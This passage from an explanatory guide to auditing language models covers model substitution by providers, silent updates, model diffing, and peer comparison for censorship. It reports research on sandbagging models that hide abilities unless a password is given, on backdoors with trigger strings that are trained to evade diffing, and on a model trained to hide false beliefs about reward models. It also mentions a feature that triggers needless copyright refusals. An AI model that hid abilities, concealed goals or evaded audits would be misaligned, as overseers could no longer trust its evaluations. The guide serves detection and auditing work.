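A wider range makes cheating harder to detect. When they recalibrated Model Equality Testing for the same range, it stopped flagging honest providers, but it never detected a 10% swap in 200 requests with short answers. Their own method detected such swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a brief test, though a dishonest one could be among them. In one of the other three combinations, the previous Qwen release, as served by the developer, replaced the current one in long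 answers. The audit detected this at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers, so a pass would not be evidence against that substitution.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can use a much narrower range. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider shares the random seed, which determines every "random" choice of token. The auditor then replays the choices on a trusted copy, and over 98% of the tokens match exactly. The auditor can detect weights stored in four bits within 300 tokens. But when the researchers accepted two kinds of processor as legitimate, a slight change of temperature became hard to detect in one of their two models.

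What belongs in the range depends partly on what the customer was promised. Mei and colleagues include some weights stored in four bits, which a hospital might reject. System prompts are even harder to judge. A line such as "You are a helpful assistant" is harmless, but in 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X went wrong three times because somebody had modified its system prompt, and its maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees. An auditor who counts every system prompt as legitimate would have to pass that service. It is best to agree with the customer on what the range includes and register it before the test, because each side will want to change it afterwards.

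### When the weights are not public

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download their main models. An auditor can check a reseller by using the maker's own service as the reference, but can check the maker only against earlier answers that someone saved from the service.

For the permutation test, the auditor should store at least ten answers to each prompt on the day of the main evaluation, then repeat the prompts in April and run the test on the two sets. It helps to collect the first set in two sessions some days apart. If the answers from those sessions already differ, the service either varies a good deal or changed in between, and the stored answers are a poor baseline either way.

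Frequent checks of this kind get expensive, but they can cost much less on services that return the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token back and record these logarithms. They average the values over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in models they had altered themselves. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the logarithms.

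Researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Endpoints at the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year each, and those at Chutes about 0.8 times.

Such an alarm doesn't show what changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a test of whether the model's weights are still the same, but notes that new software, different processors or a request sent to a badly configured server can also alter the output. A sensible response is to rerun the main evaluation, which costs far more than 14 cents but is only needed when a change has been detected.

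### Updates under the same name

An archive represents the evaluated model only if the service was running that model both when it was evaluated and when the archive was saved. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model's name stayed the same throughout. If an auditor had saved a baseline during those four days, a later comparison would have made the normal model look like the changed one.

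A model name with a date in it is supposed to refer to a version that doesn't change. OpenAI also labels answers with a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months for six model names and found that none of the names, including the dated ones, had a code stable enough to rely on. A new code may only mean new hardware, so the models' behaviour didn't necessarily change, but an outsider can't use the code to confirm that it didn't.

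*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose. Seven of the developers publish safety results with numbers, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. In its GPT-5 report, for example, OpenAI covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't say whether it tested the version dated 7 August 2025, which customers can request. Anthropic comes closest because it names a fixed version, but some of its figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

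The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a study that gives only the model's name could be about any of the ten. Changes to existing models often go unreported. Of the nine developers scored, eight publish a list of changes, but only three document changes in the behaviour of particular versions. One person scored them from public documents and a co-author checked the evidence, so a few of these counts may be off by one.

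The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a checksum of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can return to the exact one they tested, provided that Replicate actually runs the file it names. Auditors should read the contract before they start, because six of the nine developers' terms either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking.

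### When a difference does harm

Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming problems. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the score differences. Some pairs produced very different text but scored almost the same, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways.

To find out whether a difference harms customers, the auditor has to measure something customers care about. The invented company could compare the failure rates of Meta's published model and the hosted one on the same refund requests, using the blind marking and two-point limit described earlier. It should also compare how often each model refuses harmful requests, because a model can stay accurate on refunds while refusing fewer of them. If customers will ask about politics, the test should include political questions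 too, since some hosted models answer them differently from their downloadable copies.

The hosted model might be better. If the whole interval lies within two points, the company has a different product from the one it ordered, but not a noticeably worse one for refunds.

A customer can lose money even when the answers are good enough. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models, which were among the most expensive on the list. On seven platforms that sold the same two Claude models at a low and a high price, about 16% of the answers at the low price did not match the official service, compared with 5% to 8% at the high price. Substituting cheaper models at the low price would explain the difference, but different settings might too. An auditor would want a reseller's invoices or routing records before accusing it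 of fraud.

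## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Suppose the provider does serve the model it promised, and the company fine-tunes that model on 20,000 of its old customer conversations to teach it the company's refund rules. The model may also learn to put off angry customers with excuses, because the staff who wrote the old replies often did, and nobody at the company would think to test for that.

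An auditor who reads only the assistant's answers will notice many odd habits, most of which come from the base model. Giving the base model the same messages shows which habits the training added or removed. Suppose the assistant apologises in 31% of its answers and suggests a phone call in 12%, while the base model apologises in 30% and suggests a call in 1%. The training made phone call suggestions much more common but barely changed how often the model apologises. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed.

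Unlike someone testing whether a service runs the stated weights, this auditor already knows that the two models differ and wants to know how.

### Comparing the answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, have a language model do most of the reading:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts to both models. Theirs came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
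2. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
3. A program groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more harmful advice".
4. A judge model tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It decides which of the two answers fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does.

The last step measures how often the hypothesis applies (its frequency) and, when it applies, how often it identifies the right model (its accuracy).

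They compared this with a more elaborate method, which feeds both models' answers to a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break down that model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them recognisable concepts. Features that appear much more often with one model's answers become the hypotheses. The two methods were about equally accurate, and the simple one usually described differences at a more useful level. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simple method reported tables and the elaborate one reported vertical bars and hyphens. (A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.)

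Both methods also worked on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time it applied. Only the simple method detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method worked on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could bring out this assumption, and even those did so rarely and inconsistently. Instead, the methods detected shorter and sometimes broken answers. These were real differences from the base model, but they were side effects of the training.

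Adding more prompts is an inefficient way to find rare habits. If a habit appears in one answer in 1,000, an auditor who uses 1,000 prompts will miss it 37% of the time, and a single example is unlikely to form a group in step 3. It is more efficient to choose prompts that are more likely to trigger the habit, such as messages from the company's angriest customers. But the auditor then has to guess what might be wrong, which the method was supposed to avoid.

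### Comparing next-token probabilities

Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a word that the model still almost never writes. After "The weather today is", the base model might give "whale" a probability of one in ten million and the fine-tuned model one in 100,000. This is a hundredfold increase, but people reading the answers would be very unlikely to notice it.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such increases in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

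$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{fine-tuned}}^v(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{base}}^v(x)$$

A hundredfold rise in a token's probability adds about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to its log-probability. With the recommended settings, the auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were listed. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the average token is listed 30 times, so a token listed thousands of times is a clue to what the model learned.

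They tried this on a copy of a model from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. That model's makers had given it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and others related to at least a third of the beliefs. The top tokens also depended on the text used, and Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers.

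However, a token usually reveals the subject of a belief but not its content. "Scala" was on the list because the model believed that reward models give higher scores to Scala code with extra parentheses. Kocher and colleagues could match the token to this belief because they had the list of 52 beliefs, while an auditor would see only the name of a programming language and have to question the model about it. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step. It requires every token's logit from both models, so an auditor usually needs the weights or the developer's help.

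### Comparing activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its base model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, subtracted the activations in the middle layer and averaged the differences. They found the words that the average difference corresponds to. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates whatever the training added. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they added the multiple and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

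They gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out how 33 test models had been trained. With the results and five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the test models. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. It was much worse at identifying details, scoring at least four out of five for only 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

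Minder and colleagues see the 91% mainly as a warning about the test models. Nearly every training example for such a model concerns one subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even when processing text about something else. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average score no longer rose above two, the score for identifying the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The company's 20,000 conversations are all about customer service, so the clearest trace would probably be "customer service", which the company already knows. A bad habit in a few hundred of them would be much harder to detect. Diff Mining works better on models with mixed training. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method even with twice as much unrelated text as training material.

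Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires two models of the same design, because otherwise the activations don't correspond. A crosscoder avoids this requirement by learning a single set of features that can reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations may be a real difference between the models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model in advance, since ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up made Qwen produce propaganda, and turning it down made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it had refused. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism.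 In another comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The researchers checked each feature by amplifying it in both models and confirming that only one model's behaviour changed. This check is essential because most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference. The American feature also appeared in only two of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy example, with known shared and exclusive factors, in which an apparent difference between the two kinds of feature appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the crosscoder and the number of factors.

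Crosscoders can struggle even with the simpler case of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found in early experiments. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method for this case and found a feature with a confirmed effect on behaviour in each of its ten test models. It reports a false positive rate of 0%, but it counts a "false positive" whenever a method fails to find such a feature, which most people would call a miss. The figure doesn't measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

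### Hiding the change

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger also has to worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret string in the prompt. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B and compared the methods on the same models. In one copy, the string «DEPLOY-7» made the model bring up whales. They also subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions in which the difference pushes the model's activations, and translated those directions into words.

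They then trained a second version of each backdoored model with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows how high the best whale word ranked among 72,558 words, using the best version of each method:

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |
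| Activations | 2 | 368 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can disrupt a weight comparison by reordering the units inside the model. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but subtracting the base model's weights no longer isolates what fine-tuning changed. Reordering doesn't affect the other two methods, so an auditor who suspects sabotage should compare weights and also use at least one of the others. These ranks also overstate how well all three methods work, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

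### Clean models among the suspects

A method that flags every model will catch every bad one. In the 2025 game, the teams audited only one model, and it did have a hidden problem. Not every team found the problem, even after tens of hours of work, but no team could lose by raising a false alarm, because the game included no harmless model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, changed that. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password and three clean ones, some with harmless but distracting habits. A second team had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The percentages are its stated confidence that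 each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the auditors got only Oak right, and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Flagging all five models without examining them would have got two right, as many as the auditors got in the second phase. If the game had contained only Cedar and Oak, the first-phase score would have been a respectable one out of two. Including the clean models showed that the auditors wrongly flagged all three of them. Three models are too few to measure the false alarm rate (a method with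 a true rate of 37% would flag all three one time in twenty), but they are enough to show that nobody should have trusted the verdicts.

The rules also barred the auditors from working out which original models the five came from. The clean models had to score within five percentage points of their originals on the tasks in the game, while the sandbaggers had to lose at least ten points on some task when the password was missing. If the auditors could have tested the originals, they would probably have identified both sandbaggers by comparing scores.

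In model diffing, the clean control should also be fine-tuned, like the harmless copy in Kaplan's study. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls undermined two apparent successes. For a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, comparing weights turned up refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but for one of the two ways they trained this backdoor, those words ranked just as high in the control. Another diffing method ranked some of the secret triggers first or second among all words, but it did so in the controls too. It had detected text from the training data, which isn't necessarily what triggers bad behaviour.

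Clean models can also reveal what causes false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 48 clean fine-tuned models for poisoned training data three times, flagging one model in the first run, two in the second and one in the third. Three of the four alarms concerned the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer to one kind of task, while the base model never used it. *CANARY* (2026) passed a similar check. Its signal appeared after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but it did no better than chance after fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens.

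The company could make a control by fine-tuning a second copy without the conversations with angry customers. Both copies would learn the refund rules and the house style, so a difference in how they respond to angry customers would probably come from those conversations. This requires a second training run, and ideally a third to show how much two runs differ by chance.

### Asking the model what changed

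Asking a fine-tuned model what it learned works poorly unless the model has been trained to answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a Llama model, then trained one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. With the add-on, an AI auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts on 56 other models, compared with 53% with the next best tool. On the copy of the 2025 game's model, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 beliefs, compared with two without it, but it never brought out the model's underlying aim of pleasing reward models.

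The trained models also report behaviours they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the add-on to the base model, it often reported behaviours from the add-on's training. Sandbagging was mentioned in 33.0% of answers from Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models and 15.8% of answers from models with other planted faults, so one such answer only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) roughly halved the rate of false reports by also using each model's training data, and detected all seven behaviours they had planted.

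Planted behaviours are easy to check because the researcher knows the right answer, but most companies worry more about unintended side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied these in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), using 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They gave 1,523 safety test prompts, in 13 categories, to the fine-tuned models and their two base models. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the shift in a category was the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. For example, if the fine-tuned model averaged 2.1 on fraud and its base model averaged 1.4, the shift would be +0.7, towards more risk.

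They trained an add-on to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in each category, and compared its reports with the measured shifts. The table gives the share of correct reports for models that it had not seen in training:

| | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the add-on | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
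| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Model with the add-on | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The add-on does much better than asking the model directly, but it beats a fixed answer by at most eight points, and by less than one in the last column. It could help someone with hundreds of fine-tuned models decide which to test first. Unlike Roxanne, the researchers had a measurement that didn't rely on the model's self-reports. However, the measurement came from a single AI judge, and the add-on may have learned to predict that judge's mistakes along with the real shifts.

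### Faults the base model already had

Subtracting the base model's results also hides any fault the two models share. If the base model and the assistant both misstate consumer law in 8% of their answers, the difference is zero, but customers are still misinformed. The same problem affects self-reports, though less severely. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours in the base model before training the add-on, the share of answers reporting them fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for the other.

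The auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with an earlier ancestor. Minder and colleagues used the raw model from before chat training as the baseline instead of the chat model. This made the total difference much larger, but their agent still identified planted false facts about as well. However, an error from the original training text will be in every ancestor, so the auditor needs correct answers or models from other makers to find it.

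Developers of closed models may also refuse to share the base model. An outsider can still compare the answers of successive releases, as Kempf and colleagues did with Gemini, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can subtract one model's weights or activations from another's. The invented company avoids this problem because it started from one of Meta's published models. With a closed model, it would have had to save the original's answers before fine-tuning.

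## Comparing a model with other models and with population data

An auditor who has no base model and no saved answers can still compare a model with its competitors. This is most useful when there is no agreed correct answer. For example, there is no official standard for how fully a chatbot should discuss its owner's scandals, but if seven other models discuss them freely and this one changes the subject, the difference needs explaining.

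Arbabi and Kerschbaum turned this idea into a statistical test in June 2026, with much the same design as *Relative Bias* (2025) had proposed a year earlier. It has five steps:

1. Choose peers from different makers, with different designs and training, and with no known link to the suspected policy. The study used eight models, so each had seven peers.
2. Choose a subject and put the same questions to every model under the same conditions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and had instructions to make them provocative, so the results apply to sensitive topics, not to everyday use.
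3. Measure how far each answer is from the peers' answers. A program called an embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Have a judge model score each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (refusal or outright censorship), then subtract the peers' median score. Medians are safer than averages here because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 8 to 9.
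5. Test whether the suspect, or target, deviates from its peers more than they deviate from one another.

For step 3, the distance of model $M$ on question $q$ is its average distance from its $K-1$ peers:

$$\delta(q, M) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{peers } P} \text{distance}\big(M\text{'s answer},\ P\text{'s answer}\big)$$

The auditor averages this over all the questions and uses a one-sided t-test to check only whether the target's average is higher than the peers'. For the judge's scores, the auditor uses the bootstrap with 20,000 repeats.

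The table shows the main results, as scored by GPT-5.2. A second judge, a Gemini model, led to the same conclusions. Neither judge was among the eight models, so neither could favour its own answers.

| Questions | Target | Target's distance from peers | Peers' distance from one another | Judge's score relative to peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about China | DeepSeek-R1 on its own site | 0.056 | 0.023 | +6 |
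| 100 about China | DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon | 0.029 | 0.032 | −0.5 |
| 100 about US politics | DeepSeek-R1 on its own site | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 50 about Meta | Meta's chatbot, built on Llama 4 | 0.052 | 0.027 | +2.75 |
| 50 about Meta | Llama 4 hosted by Amazon | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0 |

The US questions are a negative control. If DeepSeek-R1 were cautious about politics in general, it would have stood out on those questions too. Amazon's copies come closest to an unmodified baseline, and their answers suggest that the evasiveness comes from how DeepSeek and Meta run their own services. But a copy on another company's servers can still be censored. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites research that found political censorship in the weights of Chinese models.

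For a positive control, Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to the China questions. Between 25% and 100% of the answers came from DeepSeek's evasive service and the rest from Claude. The larger the evasive share, the further the model moved from its peers, and the change was detectable after one pass through the training data. Because the evasive answers came from a service that the method had already flagged, the control shows that the method can detect smaller amounts of that kind of evasion, but not whether it would detect subtler kinds.

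### When most of the peers share the fault

Suppose an auditor asks the assistants of five online shops whether a customer can return a faulty kettle after the shop's 30-day limit. By law, the customer can. Four assistants tell the customer to read the returns policy, and the fifth explains the law. Any two evasive answers are 0.02 apart, and the frank answer is 0.06 from each of them. The judge gives each evasive answer an 8 and the frank one a 1.

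| Target | Distance from peers | Peers' distance from one another | Judge's score relative to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evasive assistant | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The frank assistant | 0.06 | 0.02 | −7 |

Measured by distance from its peers, the one sound assistant looks deviant. The judge's test flags only scores above the peers', so it doesn't flag that assistant. It doesn't flag the evasive assistants either, so all four pass both tests.

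Real models could easily produce this pattern. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in Chinese. The four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others at most 2.8%. With the four Chinese models as its peers, GPT-4o, which refused nothing, would have been the odd one out. (On 30 less sensitive questions, which served as a negative control, the gap between the two groups was much smaller.)

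Arbabi and Kerschbaum address this by treating every model in turn as the target, with the other seven as its peers. In a good group, the tests should flag only the suspect. If both tests flag one of the peers, the auditor removes it or audits it separately. If the suspect barely stands out from the next model, the group is too mixed for a clear result.

On the questions about China and Meta, this procedure flagged only the expected model. On US politics, the distance test also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, so it failed its negative control. Neither judge confirmed these extra flags, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute to differences in style. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on the judges, since no outsider knows whether Meta has a special policy on US politics. Distance alone is not enough evidence to accuse a company.

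Taking turns doesn't solve the problem of a group whose members share a fault. Among the five shops, it would flag only the frank assistant, and the other four would look reassuringly similar. For this reason, Arbabi and Kerschbaum call their check necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that their peer models were mostly Western and that Eastern ones could have led to different results. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, give the same warning about a cluster of political features that they found in a Qwen model but not in four American and French ones.

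According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a model's region influences its training text, languages and moderation rules. Comparison models from the same region are therefore likely to share a slant. As with a panel of judges, seven such models may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

Some faults affect every model an auditor could choose. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit that used venture pitches, found the same bias in all the models it tested, so comparing them with one another would probably not have revealed it. Auditors should also save the comparison models' answers, as they would any other baseline, because providers retired, removed or changed four of the models during that 13-month audit.

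### Changing the request instead of the model

Results for groups of models can depend on one or two models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave four Chinese and four US models harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between the Chinese and US refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, this 18.4-point difference fell to −0.9 points.

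Eight models can be divided into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways. About a quarter of those divisions give a difference between the groups of at least 18.4 points, so even the full comparison is weak evidence.

Their other experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One model, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

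| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the gap in the first row, because the same models received all three versions. The invented place is a negative control that tests whether the models react to any unfamiliar setting. The surprising result in the second row suggests that US models aren't a neutral comparison group on this subject either.

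The experiment doesn't show whether regulation, training text or company policy caused the gap. It also can't detect a slant that stays the same wherever the request is set. But when an auditor suspects that a model treats one country, company or person differently, this comparison is stronger than a comparison with peer models and costs less.

Auditors should also vary the language. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models did. In a later evaluation, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so an auditor who tested only in English would have greatly underestimated the problem.

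### People as the reference population

For some AI outputs, the natural reference population is people. Researchers and companies increasingly use synthetic personas, which are invented people with an age, a home region, a job and a life story. The invented company might try its assistant on a million of them before an update. The test would be useful only if the personas resemble real people. To show that they do, their makers often match them to official statistics one trait at a time. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), which describes one such dataset, checks traits such as education and marital status against public tables but says this doesn't validate combinations of traits.

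Suppose a country's census lists 500 men and 500 women in work, and 100 of the 1,000 operate machines. A set of 1,000 personas has exactly the same totals:

| | Male machine operators | Female machine operators | Men in other jobs | Women in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 90 | 10 | 410 | 490 |
| Personas | 70 | 30 | 430 | 470 |

Each trait matches perfectly, yet the personas include three times too many female machine operators. To measure the loss, an auditor can use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the traits are unrelated) to 1 (one trait determines the other):

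$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(m-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two traits were unrelated, $n$ is the number of people, and $m$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, in the table of one trait against the other. V is 0.27 for the census and 0.13 for the personas, so the association is about half as strong among the personas.

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) applied this ratio to Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million invented Korean adults that NVIDIA released in April 2026. The personas closely match official figures on sex, age and province, with an average error of 0.06 percentage points in a province's share. But according to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and degree subject affect a persona's job independently of one another. Bae used this disclosure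 to decide where to look, and flagged any combination with a ratio below 0.7, a rule-of-thumb threshold.

| Combination | V, personas | V, reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Degree subject and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
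| Birth year, sex and first name (negative control) | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status (negative control) | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

Military service is the easiest failure to understand. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. No official table gives the full combination, so Bae built this reference from the conscription rules and published counts. Among the personas, 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share is higher for men in their early thirties.

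Degree subjects are also less closely linked to jobs among the personas than among real graduates. In a survey of Korean graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of personas with education degrees. The survey covers recent graduates and dates from 2018, which could explain part of the gap. But when Bae kept only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees, the gap grew.

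The result for sex and occupation is less certain. Women hold about 29% of machine-operating jobs among the personas and 10% in the official figures. But Bae sorted 2,120 job titles into official categories, mostly with an automatic rule. After a partial review by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. The personas still understate how much men's and women's jobs differ, but whether they fail the test depends on how the titles are sorted.

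Bae expected no mismatch in the two negative controls and found none. In one of them, old-fashioned names belong mostly to old personas. The results show that the method doesn't flag every combination, but they show little else, because NVIDIA may have copied these patterns directly from the official tables.

A ratio near 1 can also hide errors, because V measures the strength of an association but not its direction. The labour-force row passes with a ratio of 1.09, but 61% of male personas under 30 are in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men that age. Among men aged 60 and over, the figures are 44% for personas and 58% for real men. An auditor has to check the individual cells as well as the ratio.

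### When official data are a poor reference

Official statistics can disagree with one another. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the same Korean personas with several official sources by combination of sex, age group and province. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share over all 204 combinations. This distance is the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup defined by those three traits.

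The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 population register and 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. A random sample of a million people from that census would differ from it by about 0.56 points by chance.

The register includes Koreans who live abroad, while the census counts only those who live in the country. In autumn 2024, the two sources differed by 0.70 points, which was more than the personas differed from the census. Including foreign residents changed the census figure by 1.31 points.

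The date of the population data matters just as much. The share of personas aged 70 and over is 1.13 percentage points too low compared with the April 2026 register, but it nearly matches the January 2025 register. The difference arises because the real population aged between those dates. An auditor who used only the later register might wrongly conclude that the software is bad at representing old people.

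Very old population data can change the result of a comparison. When Bae checked NVIDIA's Indian personas, four occupation groups were out of line with a labour survey from 2023–24, and seven were out of line with India's 2011 census. Reweighting the personas to match newer figures corrects the shares of the traits used in the weighting, but it doesn't make a 70-year-old persona answer questions as a real 70-year-old would.

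Official figures also don't show how a system ought to treat people, because they only describe how people live. In a hiring tool, matching the figures might be a fault. Bae can't tell whether NVIDIA deliberately included more women machine operators, and treats the gap as a failure to match the population rather than as evidence of unfairness.

Song and Hong advise choosing a reference that matches the population the user wants to represent. For a Korean election poll, that population is the registered electorate. For the invented company, it is the people who contact its assistant. If most of them are under 40, personas that match the census will be too old.

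## Using new test questions to check benchmark scores

A reference group can also consist of test questions. Suppose the invented company chose its base model for its 88% score on a public test of customer-service questions. The test has been online for two years, and developers train language models on text from the internet. If the training text included the test and its answers, the model may have repeated some answers from that text instead of working them out, in which case it will do worse than 88% on questions from real customers.

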